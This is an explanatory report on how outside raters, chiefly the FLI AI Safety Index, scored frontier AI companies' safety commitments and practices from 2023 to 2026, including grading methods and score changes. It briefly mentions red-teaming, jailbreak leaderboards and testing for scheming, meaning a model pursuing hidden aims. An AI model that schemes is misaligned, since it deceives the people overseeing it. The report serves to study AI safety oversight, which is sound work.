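# External ratings of frontier AI companies' safety practices over time

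## What the ratings assess and what would count as deepening

External safety ratings are public scorecards in which outsiders judge how well an AI company manages the dangers of its own models. They cover frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four have appeared more than once since 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, runs an AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard website by a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores how much developers disclose about their models.

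In 2023 and 2024, the companies mostly made promises where a legislature might have made rules. A rating can help outsiders judge how substantial those promises are, and repeated ratings should show whether they have become more substantial. How well repeated ratings can show this depends on what the raters assess and what they count as "more substantial".

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies accepted a set of voluntary commitments from the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the agreement, contains eight commitments. The companies would red-team their models (attack them on purpose to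 find out what they can be made to do), using both their own staff and outside experts. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they would prioritise research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, though it is hard to see how a company could break that last commitment.

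The commitments were narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the companies intended all the commitments to lapse once regulation covered the same ground. The text sets no danger threshold or penalty. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

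The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on paper. The first sixteen signatories included Samsung, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and state what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The White House text has no such pause commitment, meaning a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated dangers arise without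 adequate safeguards.

Other parts of the Seoul text are less strict. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons. They reaffirm outside red-teaming as a best practice, but the paragraph on outside involvement commits them only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks.

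### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

A company usually ties its safeguards to what its models can do. It names a way a model might cause great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which that harm becomes a serious possibility. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Staff test new models for signs of the capability. If a model has reached the threshold, the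 company has to strengthen its safeguards, with tighter security around the weights and with filters or access limits that keep users from exploiting the dangerous skill. If it cannot do this, it halts deployment or development.

Not every framework has all of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. This matters because a less thorough test can miss a capability the model has, and the threshold then never triggers a response. These counts record only whether an element is present, so a firm rule and a loose intention count the same.

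Frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Each edition (dated release) of a rating can assess only the version in force when the raters collected their evidence.

### Promise, disclosure and conduct

A rating can measure what a company promises, what it discloses or what it does. Disclosure here means anything a company tells the public or a rater about its safety practices.

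*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of SaferAI's ratings, scores the promises companies make in their written frameworks, and lists as a limitation that these commitments may not match practice. The Stanford index scores disclosure. FLI and AI Lab Watch score a mix of promises, disclosure and conduct, though much of what they can know about conduct comes from companies' own statements.

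Outside testing before release shows how much the three can differ. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* described the White House commitments as the first time that all the signatories had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before public release. Later in 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to pre-release testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. A rater who scored conduct that spring would have distinguished one company from the other three, a difference that scoring only the promise would have missed.

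A company can also do more than it has promised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for a limited preview for capability assessments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the public launch followed on July 9. OpenAI did not have to change its framework to do this, so a score based on the framework's text would not have changed.

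Relying on what companies disclose can also distort the ratings. A company can give an outside testing group two weeks of access and publish nothing about it, or write favorably about a test too short to reveal much. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tries to narrow this gap with a questionnaire, which includes six questions on external testing before deployment in the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). However, the answers are still self-reported, and a company that doesn't respond may look worse than it is.

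The gap between promise and conduct extends beyond testing. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Some of that difference may come from disclosure, since watermarks are meant for outsiders to detect, while companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet.

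### Four ways a commitment can deepen

Deepening means that commitments become more demanding, more specific, more binding or better verified. Each change leaves evidence that outsiders can look for.

A commitment becomes more demanding when the company has to do more, or has to do it sooner. Comparing two versions of the same framework shows the change. For example, a safeguard that used to apply at public release might now apply as soon as staff start using the model internally, or the newer version might add a danger with its own threshold. The comparison shows weakened commitments just as clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions that depend on competitors.

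A commitment is specific if an outsider could tell whether the company had broken it. Commitments become more specific when a checkable term replaces a loose one, as when "severe" harm becomes a stated level of damage or "may consider pausing" becomes "will pause". There is a lot of room for such changes, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing.

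A commitment becomes more binding when the company loses some of its freedom to set it aside. One sign of this would be a named officer or committee with the power to stop a release, whom the chief executive cannot overrule. FLI's 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal risk-review body. Penalties imposed from outside can also make a commitment more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the fine for violating one's own framework at up to $1 million per violation, though they add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Because the legislature imposes this penalty, it is weak evidence that a company has voluntarily deepened its commitment. The prospect of fines also gives companies a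 reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

Verification is better when someone outside the company checks whether it kept the commitment and can report the result. The evidence would be a published account in which an auditor or testing group states what access it had and what it found. A company's remark that it consulted experts would not be enough. Most companies are not close to this. In the SaferAI assessment, seven of the twelve scored zero even on involving internal auditors, who are company employees.

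A company's total score can rise while one of the four components gets worse. Suppose a company replaces "we will pause if the risk becomes unacceptable" with "we will pause if the model passes this test and no competitor has released one that passes it". The new rule is more specific but less demanding. Raters could reasonably raise the company's score if they reward clarity, or lower it if they reward caution.

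### Why spread is not depth

The most quotable figures about voluntary commitments are counts of companies. Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, and METR counts four more since. The first version of METR's comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 version covers twelve. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025. In December 2025, METR's running list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had still not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

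These figures measure spread, or how many companies have made some promise of a given kind. Spread matters because the least careful developer can still cause harm. But a twelfth framework is not evidence that the first has become stricter, and the newer frameworks do not always address the same kinds of risk. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains of use, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risks.

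New entrants can also distort an average. If three companies score 30 out of 100 and three new ones enter at 10, the average falls from 30 to 20 even though no company has weakened its practices. Strong newcomers would raise the average even if no company had improved, and could hide backsliding among the original companies. Looking for depth therefore requires tracking each company that appears in every edition under comparison.

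### The editions from October 2023 to July 2026

The table lists the editions of the four ratings in order of date.

| Date | Rating | Companies | What the raters assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foundation Model Transparency Index | 10 | Disclosure about each developer's main model |
| April 2024 | AI Lab Watch, first scorecard | at least 5 | Safety practices and plans, from public information |
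| May 2024 | Foundation Model Transparency Index | 14 | Disclosure about each developer's main model |
| October 2024 | SaferAI | 6 | Risk-management practices |
| December 2024 | FLI AI Safety Index | 6 | Promises, disclosure and conduct in six domains |
| 2025 | AI Lab Watch, second scorecard | at least 5 | Safety practices and plans, from public information |
| July 2025 | SaferAI | at least 5 | Risk-management policies |
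| July 2025 | FLI AI Safety Index | 7 | Promises, disclosure and conduct in six domains |
| December 2025 | SaferAI | 12 | Text of published safety frameworks |
| December 2025 | FLI AI Safety Index | 8 | Promises, disclosure and conduct in six domains |
| December 2025 | Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 | Disclosure about each developer's main model |
| July 2026 | FLI AI Safety Index | 9 | Promises, disclosure and conduct in six domains |

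The date of the first edition is debatable. The Future of Life Institute now lists it under November 2024, but the press coverage collected in its *AI Safety Index* (2024) starts in mid-December, and the table dates the edition by that coverage.

The number of companies rated changes from edition to edition, and SaferAI has also changed what it rates. Its first ratings, which Chow (2024) reported in TIME, graded companies' risk-management practices, including how they tested their models for flaws. By December 2025, SaferAI was scoring what companies had written down.

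The ratings from FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all began in 2024, so none of them has a score for 2023, the year of the White House commitments and of Anthropic's first framework. If a company did its main work on safety policy in 2023, these ratings don't show that improvement, and a company that did nothing until the Seoul summit can appear to have improved faster. Only the Stanford index has a 2023 edition, but it scores disclosure, so it can't be used as a baseline for companies' commitments or practices.

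## How the FLI AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The AI Safety Index gives each company a letter grade and a score on a scale from 0 to 4.3. FLI's staff gather the evidence, a small panel of outside experts grades it, and FLI averages their grades. No formula assigns points to particular safety practices. A company's grade can therefore change because the company changed its practices, because it disclosed more, or because different people judged it against a different list of indicators.

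The first of the four editions came out in December 2024. FLI calls the next three Summer 2025 (July), Winter 2025 (December) and Summer 2026 (July).

### Choosing indicators and companies

FLI sorts its indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment covers how a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders also test it. Current Harms covers the model's results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), along with topics such as watermarking and user privacy. Safety Frameworks covers the company's written safety framework, and Existential Safety covers its plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance & Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing covers what the company publishes, which voluntary agreements it has joined and how it lobbies on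 safety laws.

FLI's Summer 2025 report gives five criteria for choosing an indicator. It should reveal real differences between companies, favour actions over statements, rest on enough public evidence, have a clear definition, and reward exceptional practice. The need for public evidence excludes some important subjects. For example, no indicator covers spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, although protecting weights was one of the 2023 White House commitments. The need to reveal differences also means that if every company adopted a practice, FLI would have a reason to drop the indicator for it, even though universal adoption would be clear progress.

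FLI does not always favour actions over statements. According to its report on the Winter 2025 edition, it added three indicators to Information Sharing that record whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments, and FLI's own statement of October 2025. That statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. An older indicator in the same domain records whether the company answered FLI's survey. Two of the domain's ten indicators therefore measure how a company responds to FLI, and a company could refuse both requests and still run a careful safety programme.

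For the first edition, FLI picked the companies it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) to make the group more global. Since Winter 2025, it has mainly used a public leaderboard of model performance to choose companies. It kept Meta in Winter 2025 although Meta had no model at the frontier, and made a similar exception for DeepSeek in Summer 2026. In 2026, FLI also decided to cover at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and added Mistral as the European company. FLI has never dropped a company, so all four editions include the original six: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

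### Collecting the evidence

FLI's researchers start with public sources. They read research papers, policies, testimony to lawmakers, news reports, benchmark results and model cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their abilities and the tests they went through. The researchers prefer a company's own documents to second-hand accounts, though journalists sometimes report what a company has kept quiet.

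A survey fills some of the gaps. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the full report on the first edition, describes an 85-question survey that only xAI and Zhipu AI answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. FLI then cut the survey to 34 questions, mainly about whistleblowing, outside testing and companies' internal use of their own models. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered it in Summer 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI did not respond. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is the only company that has answered every time. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have never answered.

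The 2026 survey also asks companies whether each outside tester has financial or governance ties to them or depends on them commercially. The answers are useful for judging whether commitments have become better verified, since a company can pay a tester and control what it publishes.

Companies get credit just for answering the survey. In 2024, FLI took one "grade step" off the transparency grade of companies that did not engage. FLI did not define a step, but it considered and dropped a bonus for smaller companies that it described as both a third of a grade step and a third of a point. This suggests that a step is a full point, in which case the penalty lowered a company's overall score by about 0.17. Since Summer 2025, participation has been an ordinary indicator that reviewers weigh as they like.

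The survey answers can also raise a grade because they contain evidence that isn't public. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy, but FLI says the details in its survey response earned it the highest "governance-quality assessment" of any company. Its score for the whole domain was third best. The policy could have been in force for years before FLI's reviewers saw those details, so the result is better evidence that the company disclosed more than that it changed its practices.

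FLI's staff put all this material into grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, the sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it and the evidence on each company, with links to the sources. The Winter 2025 sheets are about 70 pages long, and the reviewers had ten days to assign grades.

### How the panel grades

FLI looks for reviewers with expertise and no conflicts of interest, and most of those it invites are academics or nonprofit leaders. They give each company a letter grade from A+ to F for each domain as a whole, rather than for individual indicators. Some indicators include figures, such as benchmark results, but the reviewers decide how much weight to give them.

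A rubric in the sheets defines each letter grade in absolute terms, so that companies do not earn a good grade simply by being better than their rivals. In the 2024 rubric for Risk Assessment, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks, with external verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged in risk assessment.

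In the same domain that year, according to the FLI sheet, Anthropic had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for cyber, biological and autonomy risks, and British and American government institutes had tested an updated version before release. Anthropic had not tested for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Reviewers' grades for Anthropic averaged 2.67, a C+. For xAI, the sheet contained no published tests of dangerous capabilities, only a survey answer that the company had worked on such tests with two outside firms, Surge and Scale. xAI scored 0, so every reviewer who graded the domain must have given it an F.

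FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who find flaws. The 2024 instructions also allowed reviewers to use knowledge from outside the sheets. Reviewers can also interpret a lack of evidence differently. FLI reports that in Summer 2026, some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

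FLI assigns reviewers domains that suit their expertise, so not all of them grade every domain, and a domain score can rest on a few people's judgement. In 2024 at least four people graded each domain, and in Winter 2025 FLI required at least three. FLI mentions no minimum in its descriptions of the grading for the two summer editions.

FLI has kept each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank, but outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed or recalculate a score using only the reviewers who served in two editions. Because nobody scores individual indicators, outsiders can trace a change in a domain grade to its cause only through FLI's published comments.

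### From letters to an overall score

FLI converts the letters into numbers on the grade-point scale that American schools use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0 and a B- 2.7. The values continue in the same pattern through C+ (2.3), C (2.0), C- (1.7), D+ (1.3), D (1.0) and D- (0.7), and an F is worth 0. The rest is two rounds of averaging:

- domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain
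- overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C+ and a C in one domain. The domain score is the average, (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.43. FLI then rounds down to the nearest letter grade, so 2.43 becomes a C+. A 2.65 would also become a C+, although it is much closer to a B-.

Rounding down hides part of every domain score. Anthropic's results in FLI's Winter 2025 report show how much this can matter:

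| Domain | Grade | Lowest score for that grade | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | 3.0 | 3.18 |
| Current Harms | C+ | 2.3 | 2.43 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | 2.3 | 2.65 |
| Existential Safety | D | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | 2.7 | 2.82 |
| Information Sharing | A- | 3.7 | 3.74 |
| Mean of the six | C+ | 2.50 | 2.67 |

A reader who had only the letters would calculate a mean of 2.50 and miss 0.17 of a point. The same six letters could also have produced a mean of almost 2.83, which would have been a B-. This is a particular problem in FLI's newest edition, the Summer 2026 report, because its results section prints domain letters without the scores behind them. A company's score in a domain could have moved by nearly a third of a point without changing the letter.

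Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has, so Anthropic's A- for information sharing counted as much as its D for existential safety. If a reviewer weighted indicators evenly, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would count for about 4 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for less than 2 percent.

The Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 a C in the table but a C+ in the text above it. Under the rounding rule, a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C is correct. FLI's scorecard page also gives a C, and Google DeepMind received a C for the same score in Information Sharing in Winter 2025. However, the scorecard page describes a simpler scale from A to F, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with no values for the pluses and minuses it displays.

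### What changed between editions

FLI has kept the six domains and the averaging, and changed much of what goes into them.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 (DeepSeek added) | 8 (Alibaba Cloud added) | 9 (Mistral added) |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Joined the panel | First panel | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng | Robert Trager |
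| Left the panel | | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh | None | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman |
| Safety benchmarks | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Scale's SEAL leaderboard, Gray Swan jailbreaking leaderboard | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, HELM Safety, UK AISI/Gray Swan agent challenge, Cisco security evaluation | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, HELM Safety, Center for AI Safety benchmarks | Same as December 2025 |
| Legal context in the grading sheets | None | None | Chinese regulation, EU code of practice | The same, plus laws in California, New York and Illinois |
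| Survey answered by | xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Evidence up to | November 27, 2024 | June 24, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |

FLI's documents give different numbers of indicators for Summer 2025. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of that edition, gives 34, and the Winter 2025 report says that FLI kept "32 out of 34". However, the full Summer 2025 report lists 33, and the counts for the six domains on the FLI web scorecard (6, 8, 4, 4, 5 and 6) also add up to 33. The Winter 2025 total confirms the lower number, since FLI removed two indicators and added four to reach 35.

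The indicators changed most between the first two editions. FLI replaced its eight indicators on safety frameworks with four broader ones from SaferAI, and dropped several others, including carbon offsets and the board of directors. The 2024 list had separate indicators for conditional pauses and for compliance with public commitments, but no later edition does. Reviewers can still take both into account, but they no longer have to consider each one separately. This makes it harder to study whether companies' promises have become firmer, since these two indicators addressed that question most directly.

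SaferAI's role in the grading has also changed. In Summer 2025, FLI imported SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks into that domain. Since Winter 2025, FLI has used SaferAI's list of indicators, but its own panel has done all the scoring.

Some subjects have moved between domains. Lobbying counted under transparency in 2024, under governance in Summer 2025, and under transparency again, now called Information Sharing, from Winter 2025. Opposing safety laws would therefore have lowered different domain grades in different editions. Military use had an indicator in 2024, had none in 2025, and returned in Summer 2026 under Current Harms, together with a new indicator on how companies respond to serious incidents. By then, according to FLI, several companies that had banned military applications were seeking defence partnerships. A domain grade could therefore have fallen in 2026 because of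 conduct that the 2025 editions did not assess.

FLI dropped the UK AISI/Gray Swan and Cisco tests in Winter 2025 because they were one-off exercises without a procedure that others could repeat on newer models. Instead, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, helped run its own benchmarks on the latest models.

Eleven people have served on the panel, but only four graded in all four editions: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Not every panelist grades every domain, so the number who graded a given domain in all four editions could be even smaller.

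FLI added the legal context because its earlier reports had judged Chinese companies largely by American habits of voluntary disclosure. It tells reviewers that this material is background and sets no thresholds for grades, but the material still draws their attention to things companies do because the law requires them. In Winter 2025, the reviewers commended Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content, which national rules require. In Summer 2026, FLI wrote that Z.ai's rating largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. Such a grade may reflect real protection without indicating a deeper voluntary commitment.

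The reports also contain smaller errors. The Summer 2026 report refers to "eight companies" but names nine, and it says that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, although the highest grade in its table is a D+. It also describes a survey of 35 questions, but the four parts add up to 34. In the 2024 report, Meta's six domain scores average 0.67, but its published overall score is 0.65. None of these errors changes a company's letter grade, but they are a good reason to check FLI's tables before quoting its text.

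### The limits FLI acknowledges

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Companies control most of what becomes public, and FLI says this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. FLI also cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. If a company announces that an auditor has approved its safeguards, FLI can record the announcement and check whether the auditor published anything, but it cannot inspect the safeguards.

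This reliance on disclosure also makes some scores easier to raise. FLI's Summer 2025 report listed ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Its suggestions for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta included publishing a full whistleblowing policy. The extra credit has some justification, because employees and outsiders can hold a company to a published policy. But a company that already had a good policy could gain that credit without changing how it treats whistleblowers.

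FLI also acknowledges that its method is "rather Western-centric". The method rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and language barriers may have affected how well FLI's researchers read non-English sources. FLI added the legal background in Winter 2025 to reduce this bias. It gives reviewers more information, but it cannot replace documents that a company has not published.

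The panel's evidence and expertise are also limited. Safety culture is hard to document, so the index may undervalue it. FLI concedes that no panel can cover every relevant field, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes grading less consistent. In 2026 FLI added a warning that the benchmarks used for Current Harms miss much of the damage AI may do outside the laboratory, such as contributing to psychosis or self-harm. It advises treating a benchmark result as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

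The evidence for each edition also stops before the grades are published. The cutoff for Winter 2025 was November 8, and FLI notes that the edition leaves out Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four were out when FLI published the grades in December, so four of the eight companies already had a newer model than the one the panel had judged.

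## What the FLI grades show from December 2024 to July 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score higher on FLI's index than they did in December 2024. All of the gains came by December 2025, and all three scores have fallen slightly since. Lower-ranked companies' scores have changed more, in both directions.

### Overall scores

The scores and grades below come from FLI's December 2024 summary, Summer 2025 scorecard, Winter 2025 report and Summer 2026 report. FLI had not published a Winter 2026 edition by early October 2026. In late August, its website listed the July edition as the latest, and the previous winter edition came out in December.

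| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
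| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI gained the most between the first two editions, adding 0.78 points, while Anthropic added 0.51 and Google DeepMind 0.21. In December 2025 Google DeepMind rose by another 0.32 and OpenAI by 0.21, but Anthropic rose by only 0.03. All three fell slightly in July 2026, Anthropic by 0.01, OpenAI by 0.03 and Google DeepMind by 0.07. Anthropic's score has therefore been flat for a year, and the other two scores for about half a year.

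Grades rose most just after FLI had cut its list from 42 indicators to 33 and rewritten much of it, so the largest gains are between the two editions that are hardest to compare. Grades plateaued between the last two editions, which are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added only two.

Further down the table, DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in December 2025 and then lost 0.55. Z.ai lost 0.49, gained 0.50 and then lost 0.24. FLI changed how it presents evidence about Chinese companies midway through this period, so these swings are weak evidence about the companies' practices. xAI gained 0.48 in July 2025, stayed roughly level in December and then lost 0.52, which left it below its 2024 score. Only Meta's score has risen in every edition, and it has doubled since 2024.

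### OpenAI's C and xAI's F

In July 2026 OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, and xAI's fell from D to F. OpenAI's drop is almost meaningless, because its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. xAI's score fell about 17 times as much.

FLI's two-page summary of the edition gives both companies the same downward arrow, because the arrows show changes in letter grade, not in score. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have no arrow, although each lost more points than OpenAI.

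OpenAI's fall of 0.03 points is small. If three people grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by a single step, from B to B-, the domain score falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's fall, while xAI's fall would require more than 30. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined between these editions, so a difference of 0.03 could easily come from the change in reviewers.

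Anthropic's 2.67 in December 2025 was 0.03 short of a B-, an overall grade that no company has yet earned. Two slightly higher grades would have raised Anthropic to a B- and changed FLI's headline.

### The six domains

For the three leading companies, the table gives the four grades in each domain in order of date, from December 2024 to July 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
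|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+, C+, B, C+ | C, C, B, C+ | C, C-, C+, C+ |
| Current Harms | B-, B-, C+, B- | D+, B, C-, C | C+, C+, C, C |
| Safety Frameworks | D+, C, C+, B- | D-, C, C+, C+ | D-, D+, C+, C |
| Existential Safety | D+, D, D, D+ | D-, F, D, D+ | D, D-, D, D |
| Governance & Accountability | C+, A-, B-, B | D+, C-, C+, C | D+, D, C-, C- |
| Information Sharing | D+, A-, A-, B+ | D-, B, B, B- | D, B, C, B- |

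Most of the leaders' gains since 2024 came from Information Sharing and Safety Frameworks. If each letter grade counts as the lowest score that earns it, these two domains account for an estimated 80 percent of Anthropic's total gain, 60 percent of OpenAI's and 90 percent of Google DeepMind's. Both domains mostly assess what companies publish, so the rise is better evidence of fuller disclosure and more detailed written promises than of safer conduct.

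Almost all of the improvement in Information Sharing grades came in July 2025, when Anthropic rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI from D- to B and Google DeepMind from D to B. By then FLI had dropped its penalty for companies that did not engage with its survey and had moved lobbying to another domain, which could explain part of the rise. Anthropic and OpenAI have each fallen by one step since then. According to FLI's Summer 2026 report, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only the specification. Reviewers also criticised OpenAI for opposing California's Senate Bill 53 and for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month.

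Google DeepMind's grade for Information Sharing has been less steady. It fell from B to C in December 2025, when FLI moved lobbying back into the domain and advised the company to lobby less against state safety laws. But FLI gave OpenAI the same advice in that edition and OpenAI kept its B, so lobbying probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Google DeepMind's grade rose to B- in 2026, even though reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

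Safety Frameworks is the only domain in which any of the three leaders has improved in every edition. Anthropic rose from D+ to B-, although its latest gain may be tiny, since it already had 2.65 points in December 2025 and a B- starts at 2.70. Reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to a particular harm). They also cited its officer responsible for the policy and its provisions for outside review. OpenAI has kept its C+. Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C. In December 2025 FLI reported praise for the company for extending its framework to harmful manipulation and misaligned models, but the 2026 reviewers complained that it had no clear decision-making authority and no audit mechanism.

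The clearest recent fall among the leaders was in Risk Assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+. Their December 2025 scores were 3.18 and 3.00, and the C+ range ends just below 2.70, so Anthropic must have lost more than 0.48 points and OpenAI more than 0.30. Google DeepMind stayed at C+, but its score had been at the top of that range and could have fallen by as much as 0.38 without changing the grade. FLI says OpenAI now leads the domain, although all three companies have the same letter grade.

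These falls are hard to explain by a change in practice. In its 2026 report, FLI criticises the companies for running no human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm. It also criticises the lack of independent review. FLI had already made both criticisms in its Winter 2025 report. In July 2025, FLI praised Anthropic for running the only such trial on biological risks and gave the company a C+. Five months later, FLI noted that Anthropic's latest assessment had no uplift trial, but raised the grade to a B.

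Some of the 2026 criticism was new. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test. OpenAI had also disclosed that external testers finished only after the company had used the model widely. This is a serious gap because a model can do damage inside a company before it is released. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal use, so reviewers may have marked it down for a weakness that other companies share.

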